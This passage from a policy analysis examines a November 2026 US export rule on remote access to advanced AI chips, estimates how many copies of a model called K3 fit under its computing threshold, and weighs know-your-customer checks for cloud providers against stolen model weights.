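On 16 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, BIS released a rule to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting computing in third countries. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026).

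The rule regulates rentals through the chips themselves. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on within or between foreign countries, now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details:

- **Customers.** The rule concerns companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The location of the data centre or the local subsidiary makes no difference.
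- **Amount.** Computing is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. Data centres that share work and data as a single system count as one.
- **Later changes.** An operator that bought chips for other customers needs a licence before using them to provide such companies with more than the threshold.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Russia is also on the list.

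The rule Johnson quotes requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers". This includes finding out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, directly or through other companies. An operator cannot protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly likely, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. But the questions concern ownership and the amount of computing, so honest answers would not reveal which model the customer runs.

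A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that companies with US headquarters are exempt as long as monthly reports are filed. AWS, which rents out B300 servers in São Paulo, should qualify. Stan also lists an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

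The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule as well, including an export control on the weights of some closed models.

### When it takes effect

According to Morrison Foerster, writing on the day of publication, most of the rule applied at once, and a 90-day period applies to data centres that were already serving the companies concerned. News reports were less precise and differed on the dates. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule would take effect in 90 days, while Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licences.

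| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for certain shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already above the threshold need a licence to continue |

A data centre that misses the February deadline could "face future export restrictions". That threat is strongest for operators who plan to buy more American chips.

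### How many copies of K3 fit below the threshold?

A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the size of the numbers it calculates with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,824. For chips that handle several number formats, the highest result counts. Nvidia's GB200 racks contain 72 accelerators with a TPP of about 40,000 each, so the threshold equals the TPP of just over four racks, or just under three of the faster GB300 racks.

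The next table applies the threshold to four chips that can run K3, using Nvidia's published speeds and the number of chips per copy given earlier.

| Accelerator | TPP per chip | Chips within the threshold | Chips for one copy of K3 | Copies of K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 758 | 32 | 23 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 758 | 16 | 47 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 16 | 20 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 8 | 27 |

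The H200 allows the most copies because it has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. The rule is therefore least strict for chips with a lot of memory and modest speed.

One copy on a server with eight B300s uses less than 4% of the allowance. Twenty-seven such servers would cost about $1.7 million a month to rent and could run more than 300 of the agents described earlier, or serve nearly 70,000 people sending short requests. Larger models would also fit. If Claude Fable 5 is as large as Li's central estimate, 222 B300s could run 9 to 13 copies of it. They could also run three copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits each.

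The threshold restricts training much more than it restricts running a model. The training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would take nearly 20 years on 758 H100s. The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies in the listed countries to train advanced models, so a limit that still allows dozens of running copies is consistent with that purpose.

### Which thieves the rule reaches

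The rule works well against large Chinese companies. To rent 670,000 H100s without a licence, such a company would have to spread them over nearly 900 unconnected data centres, each just below the threshold. If it stole a frontier model and wanted to offer it to millions of customers, it would have to use chips in China, get a licence or find a data centre operator willing to break the rule.

In practice the rule may also deter some smaller customers. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused loans for related projects, and that some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. An operator under this pressure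 might turn away any Chinese company, even one that wanted a single server.

The rule doesn't seem to cover chips inside the United States, because it applies only when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from overseas. They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China, enough to run tens of thousands of copies of K3. A thief with access to those chips would not need to rent any from a cloud company.

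A criminal group in a country that is not on the list could rent any number of chips without triggering the rule. Even a group in a listed country may not count, because the rule refers to companies with headquarters and a criminal group has no registered office. Such a group would also need only a few servers, far below the threshold.

Front companies are a harder case. A company in Singapore with a Chinese owner is covered, and the operator has to look for such owners. But if the operator checks honestly and the customer deceives it, the operator has no "knowledge" of the owner and can supply the chips without a licence. The rule's effect on front companies depends on how thoroughly operators investigate ownership. They have a strong reason to investigate a customer who wants several racks, but little reason to investigate one who wants a single server.

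### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union does not require cloud companies in general to verify their customers' identities. Its NIS2 directive requires them to manage security risks and report serious incidents, and its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect those models against theft. Online marketplaces must identify the traders who sell through them, but that duty does not cover companies that rent out servers. Another EU law, due to apply from August 2026, lets investigators in one member state order a provider in another to hand over customer records. This helps after a theft only if the provider has collected accurate records.

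Britain's rules are similar. Regulations from 2018 require cloud companies to secure their systems and report incidents, and the government has since proposed extending such duties to data centres. Neither measure requires a cloud company to find out who is renting its accelerators. British and European companies, like American ones, must refuse customers under sanctions.

China has by far the broadest requirement. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires cloud companies, among others, to obtain customers' real identities before serving them. The law sets no minimum amount of computing, so it covers someone renting a single server, and the authorities can demand the records. This would make it hard for a criminal to rent accelerators anonymously from a Chinese cloud company, but it would not hinder anyone working for the Chinese government.

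### The case for wider checks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies check their customers as banks must. For customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing, companies would have to verify identities, keep records and report suspicious activity. The government would set the threshold with the industry's help and adjust it as technology changed, tell companies what to record and report, build an office capable of running the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

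Egan and Heim see two advantages in regulating cloud computing over restricting chip sales. A government can limit how much computing a customer rents, whereas someone who buys a chip can use it without limit. A cloud company can also end a rental at any time, but nobody can easily take back a chip after it ships.

The second advantage matters most for stolen weights. Cloud companies can hardly tell which model a customer is running, so checks at sign-up would rarely expose a thief directly. They would deter people who do not want to give their names, and would give investigators a lead if the theft were discovered. They would also make renting slower and riskier for people who could afford to rent a server for a few days but not to buy one. Someone using a hijacked account would avoid the checks, because the rightful owner has already passed them.

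### Objections

Cost is a serious objection to a broad scheme like the 2024 one, which covered cheap web servers and even free trials, but a much weaker objection to checking customers who rent large accelerators. A $100 check would add 5% to the price of renting a B300 server for a day and less than 0.2% to the price for a month. Tracing the owners of a company with subsidiaries in several countries would cost far more, but few such companies rent for only a day.

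Journalists, dissidents and security researchers can have good reasons to rent servers anonymously, because hackers could steal a company's copies of their identity documents, or governments could demand them. The problem is smaller if the checks apply only to powerful servers, since a website or an encrypted messaging service does not need eight B300s. Identity checks are also much less intrusive than scanning customers' files for stolen weights.

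Small providers would find the checks harder to carry out than Amazon or Microsoft would, because many have no legal department. A threshold of one large server would at least exempt rentals of single cards, which are mainly what marketplaces offer. But the scheme would also have to cover people who sublet parts of a rented cluster.

Foreign providers are a bigger problem. A US law binds American cloud companies, but a thief could rent from a company in a country without such a law. Export controls reach further because they apply to the chips wherever they go, and the United States could make customer checks a condition of selling accelerators anywhere, as it already does for H200s in China. Stan reports that Commerce may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements. But a condition on new sales would not automatically cover the millions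 of chips already in use, and it would miss Huawei's Ascend chips, which can run K3.

The hardest choice is where to set the threshold. Officials have mostly chosen thresholds with training in mind, but running one copy of K3 takes between 253,000 TPP (16 H200s) and 576,000 TPP (16 B200s). Covering every standard set-up would require a threshold of about 250,000 TPP, one forty-eighth of the figure in the November rule. A customer renting five B300s would reach it. Many ordinary businesses and universities rent that much, and any thieves would be a tiny minority among them.

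A threshold this low would be hard to evade. One copy needs fast links between its chips, so a renter could not easily split it across small rentals at several companies. Better compression would make the threshold less effective, though, since a version of K3 that fits on half as many chips needs only half the TPP. No check on rentals would affect people who run a model on machines they own, such as the cluster of 16 DGX Sparks.
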